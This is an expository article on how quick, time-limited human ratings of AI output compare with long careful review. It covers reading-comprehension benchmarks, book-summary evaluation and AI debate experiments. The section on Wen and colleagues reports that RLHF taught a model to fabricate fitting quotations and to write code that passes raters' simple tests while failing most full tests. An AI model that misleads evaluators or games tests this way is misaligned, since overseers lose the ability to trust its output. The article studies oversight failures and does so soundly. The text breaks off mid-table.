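# Long, Unrestricted Review as a Reference Standard for Quick Human Ratings of AI Output

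## What is a long review, and why compare quick ratings with it?

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge which of two answers is better, whether a summary is accurate, or whether a piece of code works, often under a time limit. A quick rating is a verdict given within a limit of a few seconds to about ten minutes, often without the text or tools needed for a proper check. A long review is a verdict from someone with no binding time limit and with the full source material, working tools, or both. Researchers have the same outputs judged both ways and count how often the verdicts differ. Long review is far too expensive to use on every output, so anyone who relies on quick ratings needs to know roughly how often those ratings are wrong, and on what kinds of items. The long reviewer can also be mistaken, so a difference between the verdicts doesn't always mean the quick rating was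 wrong.

### How a rater's mistake gets into a model

Ratings shape models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of such picks, so that it gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard version the scores have to fit the raters' choices by the rule

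$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Finally, the engineers adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Humans don't look at most of these answers. The reward model takes the raters' place and reproduces the mistakes they tend to make.

Random rating errors do limited harm here. If raters pick the worse answer one time in five, the better answer still wins 80% of comparisons, so it scores higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ and training favours it. Consistent errors can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose raters have no time to look up references, and 70% of the time they prefer a wrong answer with an invented citation to a correct answer without one. The wrong answer then scores higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and collecting more ratings from the same people only makes the estimate of that gap more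 precise. Training then makes invented citations more common. This can happen without the model having any notion of deceiving anyone, because optimisation raises the probability of whatever scores well, including answers whose flaws the raters consistently miss.

### How long raters get

Much of the public evidence on time limits comes from the raters themselves. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, drew on workers' instructions and interviews with six workers to report that raters could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023. The answers covered topics such as medication doses and state laws, in which the raters had no specific expertise. In its guidelines, Google told them to look for misleading content based on "your current knowledge or quick web search", and said that judging helpfulness did not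 require a rigorous fact check. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that Google raters had from 60 seconds to several minutes to choose between two chatbot answers. Some of them said they ended up guessing on technical topics.

The practice extends well beyond one company. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. One worker described projects with a five-minute target for reading, grading and commenting on an item as long as an essay. Another had five minutes to clear a video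 that could run for three hours.

Projects enforce time limits in different ways. The worker with the videos said that anything over five minutes went unpaid. On other projects, the task expires when the maximum time runs out, and the worker is paid nothing for it. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes tools that reassigned overdue tasks to someone else and calculated his performance measures from the seconds he spent. His tasks included reviews of generated output, and he came to think that time limits create the wrong incentive for work that needs accuracy.

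This evidence comes from a union, a blogger and contractors with grievances. The union's survey covers many kinds of data work, so it cannot give a typical figure for chatbot raters. Google disputed the claim that an automated system flagged Bard raters for slowness. It also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and nobody has shown that a hurried rating caused a fault in Bard. But in all these accounts raters had only minutes, and a rater can do little to check a drug dose in three minutes.

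### Slow judgement as the target

The idea that training should aim at considered verdicts predates today's chatbots. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that would take the action its human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* later restated the proposal. In this version, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, which is how good an action the operator would consider $a$ "upon reflection". It notes that "the operator" and "upon reflection" both still need a formal definition.

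The second of these is a difficulty because it leaves open how much reflection to ask for. Christiano worried that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities. He was more comfortable with what a person would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which is roughly what a long review provides.

Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the proposal into a machine-learning problem. His slides for a 2017 workshop, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, credit Christiano and distinguish two rewards for an action $A$. $R^*(A)$ is the approval the action would get after long thought, for example five days of it, while $R_c(A)$ is an easily obtained signal, such as a quick human judgement or advertising revenue. The two correlate, so training on $R_c$ may also improve $R^*$ at first, but Evans expected them to diverge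 eventually. The invented citations illustrate why: a correlation across ordinary answers may not hold for the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds, which can look good without being good.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with a student who wants video lectures for a piece of academic work. A recommender system can learn from clicks and likes, which mostly record fast judgements. The student would rather have the opinion of another student who had tracked down the lecturer's sources. Quick and careful judgements often agree, since anyone can tell in seconds that a lecture is inaudible or off topic. But a lecture can look useful at first and turn out to be full of errors when someone checks it.

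That checking might take five hours per lecture. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research group that worked with Evans, uses the same figure for a single label. At that rate, a million labels would take 2,500 working years of 2,000 hours each, while a million three-minute ratings would take 25. Evans and his collaborators therefore proposed a compromise, which is to collect many quick verdicts and a few long ones, and use the long ones to learn how reliable the quick ones are. Most comparisons between quick and long verdicts depend on some form of this compromise.

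Evans was also clear that the target was a person's slow judgement, which can differ from the truth. Some slow judgements depend on preferences and have no true answer. Where there was a true answer, as with the political statements in his dataset, the expert labels were sometimes wrong.

### Terms for the comparison

Five terms recur in studies of this kind. Most examples here are about an AI-written lease summary that gets the tenant's notice period wrong.

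- Reference standard: the verdict against which researchers score other verdicts, whether or not it is certainly true. A lawyer reads the lease and rejects the summary, and the researchers then count every rater who approved it as mistaken.
- Gold label: the answer that a dataset records as correct, usually a combination of several careful verdicts. Two of three lawyers reject the summary, so the dataset records "wrong".
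- Source access: whether the evaluator can read the whole text or evidence that the answer depends on. A rater with the lease open has it, and a rater who sees only the summary does not.
- Execution access: whether the evaluator can run the code or operate the product. A rater who can run a sorting function on an empty list will see it crash, while one who can only read the code has to spot the fault by eye.
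- False approval rate: the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as right. If 50 summaries are wrong and the rater approves 15 of them, the rate is 30%.

A rater with high overall accuracy can still have a bad false approval rate. Suppose 50 of 200 summaries are wrong, and the rater approves 15 of the wrong ones and rejects 15 of the sound ones. That is 30 mistakes in 200, or 85% accuracy, but the rater has approved 30% of the wrong summaries. Those approvals are the more harmful mistakes for training, because each one rewards an error.

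### What changes besides the clock

Seven things tend to change together between a quick rating and a long review: the minutes available, the source text, the tools, the reviewer's expertise, the pay, the number of reviewers, and the question they answer. Evans and colleagues already combine some of these when they distinguish fast from slow judgements, both by how long they take and by whether they use outside information.

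Raters with more expertise are usually paid more. The median wage in the Communications Workers of America survey was $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a higher-paid tier of this work, where platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers to train and evaluate models at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. A study that compares ratings from the first group with reviews from the second is also comparing two different workforces.

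The number of reviewers also affects accuracy, which is easy to overlook. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is correct in $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$ of cases. A panel can therefore be almost ten percentage points more accurate than a single rater, even if each member spends no more time on an item than that rater would.

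A quick rating and a long review can also disagree because the reviewers were asked different questions. Google's guidelines for Bard raters included a sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. According to Alba, the guidelines treated the error as minor in the context of that question, so a rater who marked the answer as helpful was following instructions. A fact-checker whose job was to confirm every statement would have rejected it, and giving the rater more time would not have resolved the disagreement.

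In an invented example, researchers take 100 AI-written lease summaries, each with one serious error. General raters get three minutes with each summary, without the lease, and approve 70. Property lawyers get the lease and two hours per summary, and approve 10. Haste may not explain all 60 extra false approvals, because the lawyers also had legal training and the lease. Now suppose the researchers also run the conditions in between, in which raters get only some of the lawyers' advantages, once with one-page leases and once with forty-page leases.

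| Condition | False approvals, one-page leases | False approvals, forty-page leases |
|---|---|---|
| General raters, 3 minutes, no lease | 70 | 70 |
| General raters, 2 hours, no lease | 65 | 65 |
| General raters, 3 minutes, with lease | 20 | 65 |
| General raters, 2 hours, with lease | 15 | 15 |
| Lawyers, 2 hours, with lease | 10 | 10 |

The top and bottom rows are identical in both columns, so a study with only those two conditions could not tell the columns apart. With one-page leases, extra time removes just 5 false approvals, whether or not the raters have the lease, and nearly all the improvement comes from having the lease to check the summary against. With forty-page leases, extra time removes 5 false approvals without the lease and 50 with it, because nobody can find the notice period in forty pages in three minutes. Neither time nor access to the lease helps much without the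 other in this case, so there is no sensible way to divide the improvement between them.

The only way to find out which column describes the real case is to test the conditions in the middle rows. Seven factors with two settings each would make 128 combinations, so in practice researchers vary one or two factors and hold the rest as steady as they can. Evans and colleagues, for instance, gave the same person more time on the same question and changed nothing else.

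## What did the long-document reading experiments find?

Long texts make the effect of a time limit easy to see, because a rater with a minute or two cannot have read them. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted a multiple-choice reading test that nobody could pass by skimming. To filter the questions, they gave each one both to people with a tight time limit and to people with none. Later researchers have reused this comparison.

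### Forty seconds or an hour with the same text

The texts averaged 5,159 tokens (the units in which language models process text), or about 3,900 words. Most were stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest were magazine articles and other nonfiction. Two freelance writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers per question. One of the harder questions is how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advert. A reader can find the advert in seconds by searching for "Chevrolet", but has to read more to work out that Sara regrets reacting before she had watched all of it.

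A quick reader first studied the question and its four options, without the text, for as long as they liked. They then clicked a button to open the text for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for keywords. After the text disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. Five people did this for each question. The ten questions in a sitting came from different texts, so readers couldn't learn about a text from earlier questions.

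An untimed reader got a text, all 20 of its questions, and instructions to read carefully before answering. Readers estimated that this took 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five readers answered each question, depending on which part of the dataset it belonged to. The timed and untimed tasks used the same pool of 45 crowd workers, who had passed a reading test that 148 people took, and each task paid about $16 to $17 an hour. Skill and pay were therefore roughly the same for both, which is rare in comparisons of quick and long verdicts.

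Quick readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. They were trying, since they averaged 83.8% on "catch" questions that the researchers had designed to be answerable in 45 seconds. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last under the same time limit, so no single figure describes what people can do in 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better search strategies, but the researchers also removed workers who performed badly, which may account for some of the rise.

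Individual untimed readers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. That figure is a little circular because the gold label was the majority vote of those same readers and the question's writer. For a cleaner test, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions on 20 texts, without counting their answers toward the gold label. The majority vote of the new readers matched the gold label on 93.5% of questions.

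The researchers called a question "hard" if most of its five quick readers got it wrong, and 49.9% of the final questions were hard. A majority of the quick readers was therefore right on the other 50.1%, so their accuracy as a panel can be compared with that of other panels.

| Whose verdict | Quick readers | Untimed readers |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, all questions | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority, all questions | 50.1% (of five) | 93.5% (of three fresh readers) |
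| Majority, hard half | 0%, by definition | 89.1% |
| Majority, easy half | 100%, by definition | 97.0% |

Pooling the answers of five quick readers barely improved accuracy, because a majority vote only helps when each voter is right clearly more than half the time. Pooling may have helped the untimed readers more. If the three fresh readers made independent mistakes, each needed to be right only about 84.5% of the time for the majority to reach 93.5%. Even at 84.5%, a single untimed reader would be about 36 percentage points more accurate than a single quick one.

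### What the gap contains besides time

The bottom two rows of the table are not useful evidence about the effect of haste, because the researchers sorted the questions by whether the quick panel had succeeded. This is why the quick panel even beats the careful one on the easy half. The sorting also depends partly on luck. A question that half of all quick readers can answer is equally likely to land in either half, and a second panel of five would solve some of the questions that the first panel failed.

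The figures for the whole dataset have a milder form of the same problem. Pang and colleagues paid writers a $1.20 bonus for each question that most quick readers missed, provided that most untimed readers got it right and found it clear. Writers also received feedback after every round. The 43-point gap between quick and untimed readers was therefore measured on questions written to defeat skimming, and it would probably be smaller on ordinary questions about the same stories.

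At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 170 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of an average text. The time limit therefore restricted both how much of the source people could read and how long they could think, and the experiment has no condition that separates the two effects. It would have been useful to let people read the story at leisure and then give them 45 seconds per question.

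Finding the right passage seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. Untimed readers also estimated how much of the text each question required. For the hard half of the questions, they judged a sentence or two to be enough about 19% of the time, and a third of the text or more to be necessary only 26% of the time. These estimates are noisy, since readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. But if the estimates are even roughly right, many quick readers failed because they never found the relevant paragraph, and would not have needed an hour's thought once they had it.

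Untimed readers earned 50 cents for each question on which their answer and their judgment of whether the question was clear both matched the most common response. Quick readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Paying for agreement is a sensible way to reward care when nobody knows the truth in advance, but it also gives someone with a defensible minority reading a reason to drop it. Some of the agreement among untimed readers may therefore reflect good guesses about what others would say.

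The researchers also discarded questions that careful reading could not settle, keeping the 6,737 of 7,620 (88.4%) that had a majority answer and that most untimed readers considered clear. This is reasonable for an exam, but it raises the untimed scores because it removes the questions that careful readers were most likely to get wrong. A company that rates chatbot answers can't discard the unclear cases. On 274 of the original questions, about 4%, the gold label differed from the question writer's own answer, so either the writer or the panel had misread something.

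*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, gave readers much more time than QuALITY's quick readers had, but their scores were similar. Expert reviewers answered four-option questions with the full document and a search function, and could give up after 15 minutes. They got 53.7% right. The median document had 54,000 words, so 15 minutes allowed one second for every 60 words, which is not very different from the one second for about every 97 words that QuALITY's quick readers had. The questions differ too much to draw conclusions from the similar scores, but as with the one-page and forty-page leases, the length of the material matters as much as the time allowed. Results also varied widely by type of document, from 22% on questions across several academic papers to 89% on records of a user's conversations with a model.

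Like QuALITY, this benchmark has a built-in gap, because Bai and colleagues sent a question back to its writer to be made harder if a reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. Labeling errors explain little of the low score. When the researchers checked 70 answers against the evidence, 68 were completely correct.

### Using the labels to score raters of AI answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the QuALITY labels as a reference standard for people rating a model's output, which none of the readers above were doing. They reduced each question to two options, the gold answer and the most tempting wrong one. A language model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The raters were 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, using the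 question, the argument and the full text.

A second experiment used programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. The reference standard was a set of unit tests, which are automatic checks that a program gives the right output for a given input. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

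Raters judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, the researchers trained the model twice from the same starting point, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these texts and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Their raters mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests.

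| Task and source of the reward | False approval rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong verdicts overall, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues summarise the rise in false approvals as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on programming. Both figures are percentage points, taken from the first and third rows. The relative increases are 59% and 62%.

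After RLHF, the model had barely improved at either task, yet raters approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On QuALITY, with the first reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of outputs, worse than guessing at random between the two options. (A rater who chose "not sure" counted as rejecting the output, so some of those errors are abstentions.) Lower effort doesn't explain the change. QuALITY raters used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

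Errors in the reference standard are also an unlikely explanation. The researchers calculated the false approval rate only on questions where the model was wrong both before and after training. If a gold label was wrong, it counted against the raters both times, so it should have little effect on the difference.

RLHF changed the quality of the model's wrong answers. Beforehand, its invented quotations were often irrelevant to its answer, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards, the invented quotations fitted the answer and the arguments were consistent. The model's programs became harder to read, which led raters to rely more on testing, and the model had learned to write code that passes simple tests. One rater declared a program certainly correct after it passed all four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full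 set.

We can't tell how many of the false approvals were due to the time limit, because the experiment had no group with unlimited time. Three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of an average text, so many raters probably never saw the passage that refuted the argument. But the first reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit in an earlier experiment on debates, and training with it still produced the largest rise in false approvals. So a reward model trained on unhurried ratings can also overvalue persuasive arguments.

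The best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem comes from a further run, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for answers that were actually correct. False approvals then rose much less. Both language models were small (7 billion parameters each), and the researchers did not vary the raters' skill or how much time they had.

### Evaluators who had already read the book

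These raters had about as much time per question as QuALITY's untimed readers, who spent 50 to 60 minutes on 20 questions, but the untimed readers had read the text before they answered. Researchers who evaluate AI summaries of whole books also rely on raters who have read the text, and they keep costs down by hiring people who have already read the book for pleasure.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 such readers for 26 recent books with an average length of 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book, and the researchers split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader judged each claim about their book as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and looked for quotations as evidence. Readers had the book open beside the claims and could search it by keyword. They spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 per book, for a total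 of $5,200.

These figures exclude the time spent reading the books. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) estimate in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read. At the hourly rate in FABLES, about $18, paying for that time would have added some $145 to $180 per book and almost doubled the cost. The 11 hours of judging per book covered about 121 claims, or five and a half minutes per claim, including the search for quotations. By time alone, that would count as a quick rating. The time limit for a verdict can be short if the reviewer has done the reading beforehand.

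How far can one trust such readers? For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read the same title, and the two readers gave the same label to 91.3% of 115 claims. Because most claims were faithful, they would often have agreed by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.62 implies a $p_e$ of about 77%, so the readers' agreement was a little over 60% of the way from chance to perfect. That is decent, but much less impressive than 91.3% sounds. The researchers also looked for claims that appeared in both the first and last summaries a reader judged. All 46 such claims got the same label both times, so the readers weren't answering at random, though a reader who misremembered a scene would also give the same wrong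 label twice.

Karpinska and colleagues got higher agreement on a task with clearer answers. Their readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, at a total cost of $3,330. Each pair had one true and one false claim that differed in a single detail, and the instructions asked for claims that were indisputably true or false. For six of the books, a second reader labelled 152 claims without seeing the answers and matched the original label on 148. The paper gives human accuracy as 97.4% (148 of 152) in one place and 96.9% in another. The second figure would correspond to four disagreements in 128 claims, and the appendix gives 128 as the number of claims checked.

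The four disagreements came from two pairs. One pair concerned whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, which the book mentions only once, and the second reader got it wrong. The other was about *The Great Gatsby*. The writer of the claims had confused the novel with the film, so the mistake was in the reference standard. Both people had enough time, but they relied on memory when checking the book would have settled the question.

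Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that people who judge from memory can verify only the surface of a book, not its fine detail. They instead ask a model about one 4,000-token passage at a time and check its answer against key facts from that passage, so the evaluator doesn't need to remember the rest. Three graduate students checked samples of the results and settled their differences by discussion. The automated evaluation agreed with them more than 90% of the time.

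The two-or-three-years mistake is the kind of error that Deng and colleagues have in mind. But the readers in FABLES could search the text, so they weren't relying on memory alone, and checking claims against single passages has its own drawback. When Karpinska and colleagues asked readers how much of a book they needed to verify each of 121 pairs of claims, they said 47.9% of the pairs required evidence scattered across the whole text. An evaluator with a single passage wouldn't have enough of the source to check claims like these. Checking by passage suits small facts, but claims about motives or how the plot fits together still need someone who knows the whole book.

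*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) focused on that harder kind of claim. Models invented short backstories for characters in 13 novels, and four annotators decided whether each one was consistent with the book. The annotators had read their books several times and had to consult the text before deciding. Each of the 795 cases took about ten minutes. Kappa was 0.78, higher than in FABLES, but only after the researchers added rules to limit interpretation. For instance, annotators had to ignore film versions and believe whatever a character says unless the book later exposes it as a lie. Without that last rule, an annotator could explain away any contradiction as a deception.

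On a subset of the cases, people scored 81.7 out of 100 against the final labels, on a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. That is well below the 97% for true and false claims. Most of the cases left unresolved came from different views of a character or from matters the novelist had left open. More time with the book would not obviously have helped with either.

Agreement can fall much further when evaluators see only parts of a book. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), university volunteers read five randomly chosen passages from each of ten AI-written books, which averaged 49,000 words. They then rated the books on qualities such as how surprising the ending was and how well the model captured the characters' emotions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.17. The researchers attribute this to both the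 subjectivity of the task and the difficulty of following such a long story. No group read the books in full, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

*LongNovel* (2026), a newer test of whether models can detect invented content in summaries of novels, also used expert readers but set them no strict time limit. The annotators, who specialise in Chinese language and literature, had to mark each invented sentence and explain what was wrong with it. When two annotators disagreed, they discussed the sentence until they agreed. Discussion can catch a slip of memory, because one reader can point the other to the page. But agreement reached this way is not independent evidence that the answer is right, and researchers who want to know how often careful readers differ have to record the verdicts from before the discussion.

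## What do debate judging experiments show about time and source access?

A rater who hasn't read a text can rely on someone who has, but that person or AI model may be mistaken or biased. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a safeguard called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a human judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that honest arguments therefore tend to win.

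In debate experiments, the debaters have read a text that the judge has either not seen or had a minute or two to skim. Researchers can change how long the judge has, how much of the text the judge sees, and who picks the parts, so the results are also relevant to quick ratings. Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer otherwise. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, the same as one who guessed.

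Most of these experiments use the QuALITY stories and take the gold labels from untimed readers as the reference standard. The judge chooses between the gold answer and one tempting wrong answer.

### Ninety seconds with the whole story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., April 2022) tested whether arguments help a judge who has no time to read the full text. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three short snippets from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

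The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the whole story. One group of trials gave them only the story, another also gave them snippets for both answers, and the last gave them the story, the snippets and the arguments. The table gives their accuracy, split by which of QuALITY's earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

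| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Quick readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Every judge already had the full story, so the snippets added no new text, but judges could click on one to go to the right place in the story. Judges' median time also fell from 69 seconds to 54.

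Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in every row, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Of 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were misleading. Workers who reported reading the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

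Snippets can also mislead judges. Each additional snippet in favour of an answer made judges 2.8 points more likely to choose it when there were no arguments on the screen, and 4.2 points more likely when there were. Some of this effect may be sensible, since a true answer often has more support in the text, but a writer could exploit it by padding a weak case with quotations.

### Would more seconds have helped?

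Parrish and colleagues also tried several time limits on a smaller group of judges. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several judges who had arguments to read said this was too short, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 seconds for the rest.

The paper gives two accounts of the results. In the discussion, the researchers write that time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In an appendix, they describe a very small gain from 60 to 90 seconds, and say that judges who had only the story gained the most from longer limits. Both accounts could be true if those judges gained a little from the longest limit while the others lost a little. That would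 make sense, because judges without snippets have to find the evidence themselves and can make better use of the time. Either way, the differences were small. The limits also rose from round to round, as judges gained practice and writers received feedback, so only comparisons within a single round are fair.

A small effect is to be expected over this range, because a judge reading 250 words a minute can read only 5% of a 5,000-word story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120.

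Judges also had little reason to use the extra time. In the main experiment they earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so someone who was right 65% of the time made 41 cents on average. If that person took 120 seconds instead of 90, they would need to be right 99% of the time to earn as much per hour. Most judges submitted their answers before the 90 seconds were up. The pilots therefore measured the effect of allowing people more time, which may be much smaller than the effect of their actually using it. (Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, but slow readers and careful readers both take longer, so this comparison doesn't settle much.)

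The same group raised the limit to five minutes in October 2022. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) mainly wanted to see whether arguments become useful once each side has replied to the other. Ten writers attacked the existing arguments, and 16 judges decided each question twice, before and after the replies. Judges could abstain.

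The researchers based the limit on a pilot in which the judges first read the arguments at their own pace and then had up to five minutes with the story. The better half of the judges, who went on to the main experiment, spent a median of 117 seconds on the second step, and the middle half of their times ran from 54 to 195 seconds. Five minutes was therefore more than they usually took, though it's only enough to read about a quarter of a story.

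Before the replies, judges with snippets but no arguments were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also had arguments were right on 72.8% and wrong on 20.4%. After the replies and up to five more minutes, judges without arguments were right on 74.8% and those with arguments on 72.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

If half of the abstaining judges would have guessed correctly, the five-minute score comes to about 79%, five or six points above the roughly 73% that judges with snippets scored in 90 seconds. But the five-minute judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers whom the researchers had already picked from 144 applicants, and a better group of people could easily account for a gain of that size.

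Changing the rewards had a clearer effect. When the researchers adjusted the bonuses so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers before the replies fell to 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them. However, judges abstained on about a quarter of the questions. A company that collects ratings might find this acceptable, since it can send the undecided items to a longer review.

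### No clock, no story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) removed both the time limit and the judge's access to the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, each debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software verified the quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A consultant had double the allowance, so a round contained the same amount of text in both formats.

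Judges had as long as they wanted, but each additional round cost them points. Their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards honest probabilities. A judge who says 90%, and is right 90% of the time when saying so, scores $-0.47$ on average before the penalty. At 92%, the average is $-0.40$. One more round is therefore worth its cost if it raises the judge's confidence from 90% to 92%.

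Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant ($p = 0.04$), and it remains significant after adjusting for who the judges were. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't devise the consultancy format until June, after some participants had changed.

Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, although they saw less of the story. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the text, while consultancies averaged 4 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Consultants also quoted more per round than two debaters combined. Dishonest consultants persuaded judges 40% of the time, which is the false approval rate. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, whereas in a debate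 the opponent can quote it.

### Judges who stop too early

Judges were wrong in about 24 debates. In 25% of these (roughly six), the judge decided after a single round. The debaters had written their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had been able to expose a lie. In a further 8% (roughly two), the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so no one could challenge the new reasoning.

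These judges had no deadline within a debate, earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, and faced only a small penalty for another round. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round still deterred them. Removing a time limit evidently doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Even without a deadline, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong.

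The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after a change of mind. This would probably help, but six cases are too few to estimate by how much. We'd also need to know how often judges stopped after one round and were right, since people may stop early because a question is easy.

Letting the debaters decide when to stop didn't work either. In early trials, debates ran until both sides agreed to end them. They often ended too soon because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who didn't.

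### What does the judge gain from a debate?

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debaters always had to expect another rebuttal, and their judges could ask questions. Their judges also depended entirely on the debaters, while a judge with 90 seconds and the full story may learn more from skimming than from the arguments.

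A simpler difference is that the two groups used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments and snippets with judges who had snippets alone. Michael and colleagues compared debate, with two opposing sides, with consultancy, which has a single adviser. They had no group that saw only quotations, so their result is compatible with the earlier one. Debate may beat consultancy mainly because both sides choose quotations, while the arguments add little.

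Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but only with AI judges. The debaters and consultants were also AI models, and each time they submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the period, judged most accurately with quotations alone. Adding arguments lowered its accuracy because they made the dishonest side more persuasive. Its accuracy was lower still with arguments but no verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could then invent parts of the story. Nobody has shown that people would respond the same way, but the ordering fits the 90-second experiment, where human judges also did best with snippets and no arguments.

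Khan and colleagues also had 21 people judge AI debates and consultancies. Each lasted three rounds, partly to prevent judges from stopping too early. The judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments over the whole project, or at least nine minutes per judgment on average. The table compares their accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo's.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
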